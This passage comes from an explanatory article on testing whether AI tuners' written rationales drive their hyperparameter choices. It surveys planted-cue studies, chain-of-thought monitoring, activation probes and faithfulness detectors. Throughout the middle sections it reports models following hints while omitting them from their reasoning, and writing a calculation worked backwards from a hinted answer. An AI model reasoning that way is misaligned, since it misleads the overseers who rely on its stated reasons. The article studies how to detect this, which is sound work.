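| Greedy: the best of the buttons already tried | 58.1% | 64% |
| Other | 10.6% | 12% |

An action counted as greedy only if it wasn't also optimal. Untried buttons have infinite values, so this can happen only while at least one button is untried. In most of these cases, the model calculated that a new button was best but pressed one it had already tried. The equivalent in tuning would be writing a rationale for exploring a new region, then making a small change to the best configuration so far.

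Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding them for the results of their actions. Both models then chose better buttons overall. With ten buttons available, the share that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for choosing untried buttons increased exploration further.

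The paper describes this as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. But the researchers reported how often actions followed correct rationales only for the 27-billion-parameter model, and only without this training. The smaller models explored better after training, but that isn't direct evidence that they became more likely to follow their own reasoning.

### Applying the test to a tuner

None of these experiments involved hyperparameter tuning, so the following procedure is a suggestion:

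1. Pick logged decisions in which the rationale came before the configuration.
2. For each one, prepare the original rationale, a reworded version, a single "..." and a rationale that blames a different setting. If the tuner sometimes blames that setting itself, use its own sentence. Remove proposed values and plans from every version.
3. Write down how the proposal should change if the tuner follows the new reason.
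4. Put each version where the original rationale stood, and regenerate only the configuration at least 30 times.
5. Compare the results with those for the unedited rationale. The logged configuration is a single sample, so it isn't an adequate control.

In the running example, the engineer replaces "the higher learning rate made training overshoot" with "the lower depth hurt". The new reason supports keeping four layers or adding more, but it doesn't support going below trial A's learning rate of 0.01. If the tuner follows its written reasons, it should now propose low learning rates less often. The table gives invented counts of proposals with a learning rate below 0.005 for two possible tuners.

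| Text before the configuration | Tuner that ignores its rationale | Tuner that follows its rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Original rationale | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Reworded rationale | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| "..." | 23 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| "The lower depth hurt" | 22 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

With 30 replies per version, the margin of error is again up to 25 percentage points, so the first tuner's small changes could easily be chance. The second tuner's count fell from 24 to 6, a drop of 60 percentage points, so the stated reason clearly affected its proposals. The reworded version made almost no difference, which suggests that the meaning mattered rather than the exact words.

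The engineer can then check whether a fact the rationale doesn't mention still influences the proposal directly. For the allowed range, they would keep the original rationale, change the range in the input and regenerate the configuration. If the proposal changes, the range affects the choice directly, not only through what the tuner writes.

The tuner can't correct an edited rationale if the rationale field closes before the configuration begins. If it can keep writing, it may add that the learning rate also differed between the trials and return to its original reason. The engineer should therefore save any text that follows the edit, so that a correction isn't mistaken for evidence that the proposal doesn't depend on the rationale.

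A reasoning model's trace may already contain the value 0.003, in which case editing only the short rationale would have little effect. The engineer has to edit the trace as well, or draw conclusions only about the short rationale.

### Models that hide their reasoning

Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their study because they couldn't access the traces. An engineer who uses such a model through a provider can't access them either. If the provider allows it, the engineer can supply the beginning of the visible reply, including an edited rationale, and let the model complete it. But the hidden trace may already have determined the configuration.

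Another option is to put the edited rationale in a new prompt and ask for a configuration. This changes the test, because the model may treat the rationale as advice from the user and reconsider it in a new hidden trace. In a case study by Hao and colleagues, a model treated an inserted thought as its own when it was in the trace, but described the same text as the user's request when it was in the user's prompt.

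A cruder test is to ask the model for only the answer and compare it with the answer it gives after reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, did this with four models on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The answer changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta acknowledges that asking for only an answer may change how the model processes the problem. The test also can't show which part of the reasoning mattered.

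The results may not be stable either. When Mehta generated five reasoned answers per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89%. The method compares each reasoned answer separately with the answer given without reasoning, so generating more of them shouldn't have changed the average much. An engineer who uses this test on a tuner should repeat it before drawing conclusions.

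## Whether written reasoning reflects the model's computation

Replacing a rationale and regenerating the configuration can show that a tuner followed its text, but not that a reader could learn from the text why the tuner made its choice. Researchers disagree about how much readers can learn from written reasoning in general. Some hold that models often make it up to fit an answer they reached in another way. Others reply that it is usually incomplete rather than false, or that it is informative when the model could not do the task without writing. It may also be working memory that the model needs but doesn't write for a reader. Almost all the evidence comes from exam-style questions, so applying it to tuning requires inference.

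### The planted-cue test

The best-known evidence for made-up reasoning comes from planted-cue tests, which check whether a model admits to using a hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B, and the models then often chose that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

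In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record the answer.
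2. Pick one of the wrong options at random, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced the answer.
4. For those answers only, have another language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

Disclosure rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

The third step matters because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to disclose. Young found 10,276 answers that were influenced by the hint, and the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of them as acknowledging it. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

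In a second method, Young accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, such as a reference to the professor in the hint, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
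| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. Many models presumably mentioned the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for their answer. The keyword check counted these mentions, but the Claude judge did not. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless we know what counted as disclosure. Different criteria may also help explain why Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 when Yanda Chen and colleagues had measured 39%. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies.

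Disclosure, as scored by the Claude judge, was lowest when the hint was about the model's own earlier answer. A tuner's history is mostly its own earlier proposals, so the tuner might return to a value partly because it had proposed that value before, and not mention this in its rationale. Nobody has tested this, but an engineer could add earlier proposals to the list of possible drivers.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and final answers for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in the trace. But the prompt asked only for a choice of option, so the answers may have been too short to include an explanation. Either way, an engineer whose log contains only the short rationale may be missing the more informative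 text.

### Whether current models still use the hints

Anthropic has said in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that these tests have stopped working because its recent models rarely use the hints. In one card, it says it does "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes and disputes these statements. It reports a replication on thirty models. People designed the experiments, and an automated system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran them.

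All thirty models still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the older ones, but much more often than the cards suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, followed a wrong hint on 24% of eligible questions when a black square had marked the chosen option in ten earlier examples.

Disclosure of hints hasn't steadily improved with newer models. GPT-5 fairly often acknowledged the hints it followed, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, despite following wrong hints more often than most of the other models. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic release only summaries of the reasoning. A summary may leave out a hint that the full trace mentioned, so disclosure rates for these models aren't directly comparable with those for open models.

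The replication also found that every model disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference comes from the study's design. Right hints counted only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding questions the model could sometimes answer unaided reduced the median difference to 19 points. Young cites a more extreme result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

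If this result carries over to tuning, it is a bad sign for stated rationales, because the unstated influences on a tuner are often helpful, such as a common default value or the midpoint of a sensible range. A model may be more likely to comment on a hint that looks suspicious than on one that works.

### The case that models make up their reasons

Barez and colleagues make the general argument that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for calling it faithful:

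- Each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on an unstated motive.
- The reasoning includes every critical cause of the conclusion.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law.

The last condition is questionable. Barez and colleagues call all four conditions necessary, but they also grant that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully.

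Besides planted cues, the evidence includes cases where a model makes an error in its written steps and then corrects it without saying so. Suppose it has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, but uses 13 in the sum and gets the right answer, 30. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33, so some of the work must have happened outside the text.

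Barez and colleagues also argue that such mismatches should be expected because a language model processes information in many components at once, while its text can present only one line of argument. When it calculates 24 ÷ 3, it may recall the result, recognise a multiplication table and do the division in parallel, then describe only the division. It may also have several routes to the same answer, with one taking over if another fails. This argument applies to any model with the same basic design, though they acknowledge that much of the direct evidence comes from smaller models.

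Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used written reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. The count is sensitive to the counting method, since the first version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), gave 244. Barez and colleagues want anyone who offers written reasoning as an explanation to also report a test of its faithfulness, but they don't want researchers to stop using it.

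### Incomplete but not false

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models fail to mention hints but deny that this makes the models' reasoning unfaithful. They planted hints in questions for three small models and found that the usual test classed at least 80% of the replies the hints influenced as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same replies.

Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings tested, and in up to 60% in one of them. A second method retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step, then prompts it for the answer without written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model presumably relied on what that step expressed. At least half of the Llama-3.2-3B replies that could be tested this way contained a step that, once forgotten, changed the answer.

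These results are evidence that the reasoning affected the model's answers. They don't show that the model would have mentioned the hint in its reasoning, which is what the planted-cue test measures.

#### Asking more than once

If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, the hint should appear in some of its other replies. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 replies per question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k influenced replies mentions the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, faithful@k reached almost 90% at k = 16. For the metadata and black-square hints, it barely rose as k increased in any of the three small models.

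They interpret the increase as evidence of incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as k grows, so some increase is almost inevitable. Suppose each reply independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 replies does so is then:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A score of almost 90% is therefore possible even if individual replies omit the hint 87% of the time. The flat results for the other hints could mean that each reply had close to zero chance of mentioning them. A tuning log normally has one rationale per trial, so the rate for a single reply matters more to its reader. Generating more rationales can still be useful, because one may mention a possible driver the engineer hadn't thought of testing.

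#### Influence that passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect in two. Let p(x, r) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model has input x and reasoning r. Let x_h be the input with the hint, and r_h the reasoning the model writes after seeing it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are:

Direct effect = p(x_h, r) − p(x, r)

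Indirect effect = p(x, r_h) − p(x, r)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept, and the indirect effect is the change when the new reasoning is substituted but the hint is left out. For example, if the probability is 10% at first, 30% with only the hint added and 45% with only the reasoning changed, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 35. In that case, the hint works mainly by changing what the model writes.

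The professor hint's indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The metadata hint, which gives the answer away, mostly had a direct effect, while the black squares mostly had an indirect one. But the metadata hint's indirect effect was negative for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model.

This agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that reasoning can carry the influence of a hint without mentioning it. A reader still can't recover the hint from the reasoning.

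The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues require reasoning to describe only the causally important factors, not every internal computation. Zaman and Srivastava call the planted-cue test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence. They disagree mostly about whether omitting such an influence should count as unfaithful. When adding a hint changes the answer, it is hard to see the hint as unimportant.

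### Tasks that need written steps

A more optimistic argument is that written reasoning is informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both this paper and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, so the two views are partly compatible.

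A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model has to reveal it.

To test whether written reasoning reflects a model's computation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), some clues helped models only if they reasoned in writing. When a model used one of these clues, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had.

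A model can use most planted cues, such as a statement that the answer is C, without any intermediate steps, so planted-cue tests tend to examine reasoning where the model needs it least. Du and colleagues found direct evidence of this when Qwen3-1.7B judged whether people had behaved wrongly in 100 described situations. Without a hint, 58% of its replies contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer, compared with only 15% when it was given a hint. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

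Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, where replies to easier problems were less likely to contain such a step. Planted-cue results may therefore understate how well written reasoning reflects the model's computation on hard tasks, but be about right for easy ones.

METR's result is limited to detecting that a model used a clue, which is easier than explaining how the model used it. A monitor might correctly detect that a tuner used its past losses, but not whether the tuner compared learning rates or just copied the best trial.

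Models also need written steps for fewer tasks than before. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring it. A newer tuner may be able to compare past trials without writing out the steps, even where an older one could not.

### Working memory

Text can be necessary to a computation without explaining it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) therefore propose treating written reasoning as stored state, the information a process carries from one step to the next. They imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and, in each interval, can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps abbreviations or bare results, and someone else reading the board could easily misunderstand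 it.

A language model works in a similar way. Let S_k be the text after k steps, starting from the user's input, and let M be the model's computation of the next token. Then:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

The symbol ⊕ means the program adds the new token to the end of the text. The model's internal results at each step depend only on that text, so only the text carries information from one step to the next.

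Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each one from those before it:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

Suppose a program prints a list of numbers and uses the earlier ones to compute the last, 42. Changing one of the earlier numbers would change the result. But the list doesn't show how the program combined them, and another formula could give the same list. A language model's written steps may likewise be the results of computations that the text doesn't describe.

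A program may also use written symbols to represent something other than what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine one that stores 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52 and subtracts 10 from each number before using it. It would work just as well as a program that stored the actual values, but anyone who took the stored numbers at face value would be misled. Similarly, a model could in principle use a phrase like "I need to reconsider this" for a purpose unrelated to its ordinary meaning.

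Levy and colleagues' point about missing steps is better supported than their point about hidden meanings. The rewording test by Lanham and colleagues gave little sign of a hidden code, and Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their usual sense.

On this view, a tuner's proposals could depend on its text even if the text doesn't explain them. For example, a tuner might write "best so far: trial A" and then propose lowering the learning rate to 0.003. Deleting the note might change the proposal, but the note doesn't explain why the tuner lowered the rate.

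### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also compare what a model writes with measurements of its internal activity. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

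The model gave this account after answering, so it resembles a rationale written after the configuration more than a reasoning trace. Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning that came before the answer. They gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that included the value 0.8 and ended with 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

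A model's activations can also show, before it writes anything, whether it will use a hint. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations to predict this. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes were as accurate as a language model that had read the whole trace, and after the reasoning they were more accurate. This fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that a model can settle on an easy answer long before it stops writing.

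#### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

If faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces in a model's activity, a program might be able to tell them apart. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS for this purpose. It starts by translating activations into words. For each layer of the model, the researchers estimated how a small change in the activations affects the last layer, on average over ordinary text. If J is the matrix of these average effects and h is a set of activations, the translation is:

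softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones that the activations make the model most likely to write.

The detector then works in three steps:

1. Take pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question. Divide each piece into five parts, and calculate the average difference in activations at every layer and part.
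2. Find the words that best match each difference. On one dataset, they included "text", "provided" and "assess", which were stronger in faithful reasoning.
3. Measure where these words appear in the activity for a new piece of reasoning, how strong they are and how they change. A logistic regression uses these measurements to classify the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful.

Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful reasoning and its accuracy on unfaithful reasoning. Guessing scores 0.5. Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternative for each model scored 0.655 with Qwen and 0.644 with Llama. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged 0.575 and 0.502.

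A detector that is 75% accurate would produce many false alarms in practice. If a log has 100 rationales, 20 of them unfaithful, and the detector is right 75% of the time on each kind, it would flag 15 of the 20 unfaithful rationales and 20 of the 80 faithful ones. Fewer than half of its 35 warnings would be correct.

A more basic problem is that VERITAS usually reads the activations of a model that didn't write the reasoning. Most of the reasoning in the datasets came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as it read this text. The detector may therefore pick up signs of unfaithfulness in the text that small judges miss, but it generally can't compare the text with the computation that produced it. An engineer would need a tuner's own activations to make that comparison, and providers of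 closed models don't normally share them.

#### Activations and causes

Reading a model's activations may not reveal why it made a choice. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe the other model's activations. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate for either of the two models studied.

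The tools' descriptions usually covered both the fact in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the fact did cause the behaviour. Likewise, finding the allowed range in a tuner's activations would not show that the range caused the proposal. Changing the range and replaying the decision would be a more direct test, and it also works with closed models.

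### What each view predicts for tuning

Nobody has yet compared these views on a tuning task, so the predictions in this table are inferences. They concern two kinds of decision: proposing a familiar learning rate such as 0.003, which a tuner may do from its prior alone, and working out what twenty past trials have in common.

| View of written reasoning | Familiar learning rate | Comparison of twenty trials |
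|---|---|---|
| The model makes it up to fit the answer | The rationale mentions overshooting, whatever drove the choice. | The rationale picks out trials that support the proposal. |
| It is incomplete but not false | Overshooting played a part, and other rationales for the same proposal mention other factors. | The rationale mentions some of the comparisons that mattered. |
| It is informative when the task needs it | The rationale reveals little, because the tuner didn't need to write anything. | The trace contains the comparisons, and a reader can check them. |
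| It is working memory | The tuner has little to store, so the text may not matter. | The trace contains results that the tuner uses later, but perhaps not how it got them. |

All four views give some reason for caution about the familiar learning rate. They differ more about the twenty trials, where the conclusion depends on whether the tuner needs to write out its reasoning. It may not need to, even with a long history of trials. The models that Redko and colleagues tested mostly stayed close to the best point so far, and a model may be able to find the lowest loss in a list without writing any steps. Attia El Hili and colleagues also found that a large model could learn from examples when its reply was too short to contain any reasoning.

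A tuner is more likely to need written steps when it has to separate the effects of two settings. An engineer could test this with an artificial history of twenty trials, giving the settings meaningless names, P and Q, so that prior knowledge is of little help. The losses would come from a formula in which low P and high Q are best. Every trial with high Q would also have high P, and the best trial would be one of these. Among the trials with low Q, those with lower P would do better. A tuner that stays close to the best trial would keep P high, while one that separates the two effects should lower P and keep Q high.

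The engineer would run the tuner many times both with and without written reasoning. If the tuner finds the right combination only when it can write, it needs the text to do the task, and the written reasoning is more likely to contain the comparison. If it does equally well without writing, the written reasoning could still be accurate, but the difficulty of the task is no reason to trust it.

A planted-cue test is also easy to adapt to a tuner. In the running example, the engineer could add to the task description that an earlier project used a learning rate of 0.02, a value the tuner rarely proposes. The following results are invented.

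| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals of about 0.02 | 2 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Those whose rationale mentions the earlier project | – | 5 of 17 |

The simple disclosure rate is 5/17, or 29%. But the tuner would probably have proposed about 0.02 in about two of these cases even without the sentence, so the sentence accounts for roughly 15 of the 17 proposals. Even if all five mentions came from those 15, the rate would be only 33%. With so few cases, both figures are rough estimates.

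The engineer should repeat the test with both a good and a bad value, since models seem to disclose helpful hints less often. They should also decide beforehand whether a passing mention of the earlier project counts as disclosure or whether the rationale must give it as a reason. A high rate would show only that the tuner reports this kind of sentence. It might not show whether the tuner would report the influence of the midpoint of the allowed range, which looks less like advice and may not seem to a model like something to acknowledge.

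## Designing and training tuners whose reasons can be relied on

The tests so far examine the tuner without changing it. An engineer who is still building the tuning loop can also make the program act on the tuner's stated reason, replace the tuner's judgement with a rule that anyone can run, or train the model to describe its choices more accurately. Researchers have built systems of all three kinds, but they have mostly measured the systems' performance and have rarely tested whether the stated reasons drove the choices.

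### Making the program act on the reason

In an ordinary loop, the program reads the configuration and ignores the rationale, but *Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the rationale too. In each round, a Bayesian optimiser suggests five candidates. A language model writes hypotheses, with confidence scores for filtering out the weaker hypotheses, and picks three of the five candidates to try. Once the search starts, the model can't add its own candidates, partly because it might hallucinate bad ones.

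As in BORA, the model's reasons can therefore explain only its picks from the list, not the list itself. The model also generates the confidence scores, so it could choose candidates first and then give high scores to the hypotheses that support them. An engineer could test this by swapping the scores between hypotheses and checking whether the picks change.

For one chemical reaction, Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that their method reached a yield of 60.7%, against 25.2% for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Their introduction gives 94.39% against 76.60%. Neither comparison shows whether the hypotheses caused the higher yields.

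#### Separating the analysis from the proposal

Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, split the work between two small language models. They had found that such models proposed widely varying learning rates when given the same prompt several times. Their loop works as follows:

1. An ordinary program summarises the trials, including the effect of the latest change and any values nobody has tried.
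2. The analysis model diagnoses the main problem, picks one setting to change, recommends a value or direction, and predicts the outcome.
3. The optimiser model receives this analysis, with an instruction to follow it strictly, and writes a short reason and a configuration.

With ten trials per task, the system came within 0.9 percentage points of GPT-4 on average over six tasks.

The optimiser model receives the analysis as ordinary input, so an engineer can replace the analysis and see whether the configuration changes to match. This works even if the optimiser model's reasoning trace is hidden. But if the analysis recommends 0.003 and the optimiser model copies it, the optimiser model's short reason is faithful only in a trivial sense. The analysis model chose the value, so its reasons need the same tests as any other tuner's.

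The instruction to change one setting at a time may be more useful. In the running example, a tuner following it after trial B might propose a learning rate of 0.01 with depth 3. Comparing the result with trial A would show the effect of depth, and comparing it with trial B would show the effect of the learning rate. Barring noise, the two effects would add up to the extra 0.022 of loss.

#### Supplying calculated evidence

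An engineer can also calculate some of the evidence and give it to the tuner. In *MetaLLMiX*, Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti (2025) trained a statistical model on past experiments with medical images to predict accuracy from the settings and the type of dataset. They calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Nine small language models received a summary of these values, along with similar past experiments, and each recommended a configuration for a new dataset.

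SHAP values explain the statistical model's predictions, and the language model may or may not use them. The reply format also puts the configuration before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice.

For a set of Alzheimer's scans, the summary favoured two network designs, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50. Bal-Ghaoui and Tiouti write that this led the language models to choose those two consistently, but in their results only five of the nine did. The other four chose EfficientNetB5, which the summary's line on network designs doesn't mention, and reached a higher average accuracy (0.865 against 0.792). A language-model judge still gave those four models' explanations at least 3 out of 4 on every criterion.

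All nine models avoided the two designs that the summary marked as poor. They might have done so anyway, and the comparison didn't include a run without the SHAP values.

#### Keeping and revising hypotheses

The system in *FGSS-BO* gives hypotheses the largest role. Each hypothesis is a record containing a past configuration, a change to one or two of its settings, the expected effect, references to the evidence, and a support score from 0 to 1. A language model proposes and revises the hypotheses. Ordinary code checks them, uses them to generate candidates, and updates their support scores after each test.

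In the running example, a record might state that lowering the learning rate from trial A's value, with the depth held at 4, will reduce the loss. The system's standard step for such a setting is a tenth of its range on a logarithmic scale. If the allowed range is 0.0001 to 0.1, the test would use a learning rate of about 0.005. The support score then changes as follows:

- If the loss falls, new support = old support + 0.12w.
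- If the loss rises, new support = old support − 0.08w.

The weight w is lower for uncertain hypotheses and imperfect comparisons. With w = 0.75, a score of 0.60 would rise to 0.69 or fall to 0.54.

When the system runs a trial to test a hypothesis, the record gives a real reason for that trial, because the program selected the configuration for that purpose. The support score is less reliable. A hypothesis whose tests succeed and fail equally often still gains 0.02w per test on average, before any penalties for age or repeated failure. A difference also counts if it exceeds 2% of the spread in past scores. With only trials A and B, that threshold would be 0.00044, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

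The main experiment searched for a good way to turn stem cells into retinal cells, using a table of past results in place of a laboratory. Most of its 120 trials didn't test a hypothesis. In 18, the system overrode its usual choice to test one, and in 19 others its usual choice happened to test one. In the remaining 83, hypotheses could influence the list of candidates, but expected improvement determined the final choice. A language model also made the predictions used to calculate expected improvement, so the records don't fully explain the choice.

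*FGSS-BO* includes a control that resembles the permuted-feedback test. The researchers shuffled the outcomes used to form and update hypotheses, but the part of the system that predicts scores still received the true ones. The table shows averages over six runs, and higher scores are better.

| Condition | Final best score | Average best score during the search |
|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0.691 | 0.494 |
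| Hypotheses based on true outcomes | 0.813 | 0.640 |
| Hypotheses based on shuffled outcomes | 0.786 | 0.675 |

The final score was 0.0275 higher with true outcomes than with shuffled ones (95% interval −0.0232 to 0.0850), so the difference could be due to chance. Going by these averages, the system kept more than three quarters of its gain when its hypotheses were based on shuffled outcomes. Much of the gain may therefore come from something else, such as a better mix of candidates.

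The control doesn't show that the hypotheses had no influence, because it compares only scores, not the configurations the system tried. The predictions based on true outcomes could also have screened out bad candidates. Six runs are too few to rule out a real benefit of up to 0.085, which would be most of the gain.

The more worrying result for someone reading the log is that the shuffled runs still recorded 30 updates to support scores. The log would contain hypotheses with evidence and test results attached, even though the outcomes came from other configurations. Careful records don't make a hypothesis true or show that it improved the search.

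The researchers also replaced the records with a prose summary that the model rewrote each round. This version reached a final score of 0.785 and an average of 0.646, so the records helped the final score slightly but not the average. The records' main advantage is that each makes a specific, testable claim. Testing can lower a trial's score, though. In 11 of the 18 trials where the system overrode its usual choice, the usual choice would have scored higher.

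### Writing the decision rule as code

An engineer can avoid relying on a stated reason by having a program choose the configuration. Suppose the program follows the rule from the permuted-feedback example, which lowers the learning rate of the best trial so far and keeps its depth. Anyone who reads the code can see that it never compares the two learning rates. Without the code, it would take many replays to establish this.

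The code might still include a comment that the rule prevents overshooting. That comment is another rationale, and deleting it would not change any proposal.

#### What an explicit rule costs

Chen and colleagues measured how performance changes as a language model has less control. They used two synthetic functions with anonymous settings and two hyperparameter-tuning tasks, with four runs of each. All the scores in the table come from these four tasks, so they can be compared with each other but not with the benchmark's averages over other tasks.

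| Who chooses the configuration | Score | What an engineer can recompute |
|---|---|---|
| An agent, free to analyse the history and write code | 0.569 | Any code that it ran, but not its final decision |
| A statistical optimiser, steered by a language model | 0.516 | The proposal, given the model's instructions to the optimiser |
| A program that a language model wrote in advance | 0.501 | Every proposal |
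| A fixed statistical optimiser | 0.451 | Every proposal |

In the steered version, the language model chose the acquisition function and the kernel, which sets the statistical model's assumption about how smooth the objective function is. The optimiser then calculated the next configuration. This version kept a little over half of the free agent's advantage over the fixed optimiser, and the programs written in advance kept a little over two fifths.

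The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of task, which appears when the benchmark's separate scores are averaged by type.

| | Synthetic functions | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Program written in advance | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fixed optimiser | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The written programs, which make the rule explicit, did about as well as the agent on the synthetic functions but 0.15 worse on hyperparameter tuning. One likely explanation is that the agent could use the model's prior knowledge of what the settings meant, while the programs searched numerically. If so, explicit rules do worse mostly because they lose that prior, which is also the part of the model's decision that is hardest to inspect. There were only two tasks of each kind, however, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

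#### What the code leaves open

A language model produced the programs by revising a working optimiser up to six times, using scores from four practice tasks. The researchers then froze the code and ran it on new tasks without further help from the model. They did this three times for each kind of task.

One of the resulting programs switches acquisition functions after the first 12 trials. The code shows when the switch happens, but not why the model chose 12. The model could have learned this from the practice scores, remembered a similar program from training, or picked a round number. If it gives a reason, the engineer still has to judge whether that reason explains the choice.

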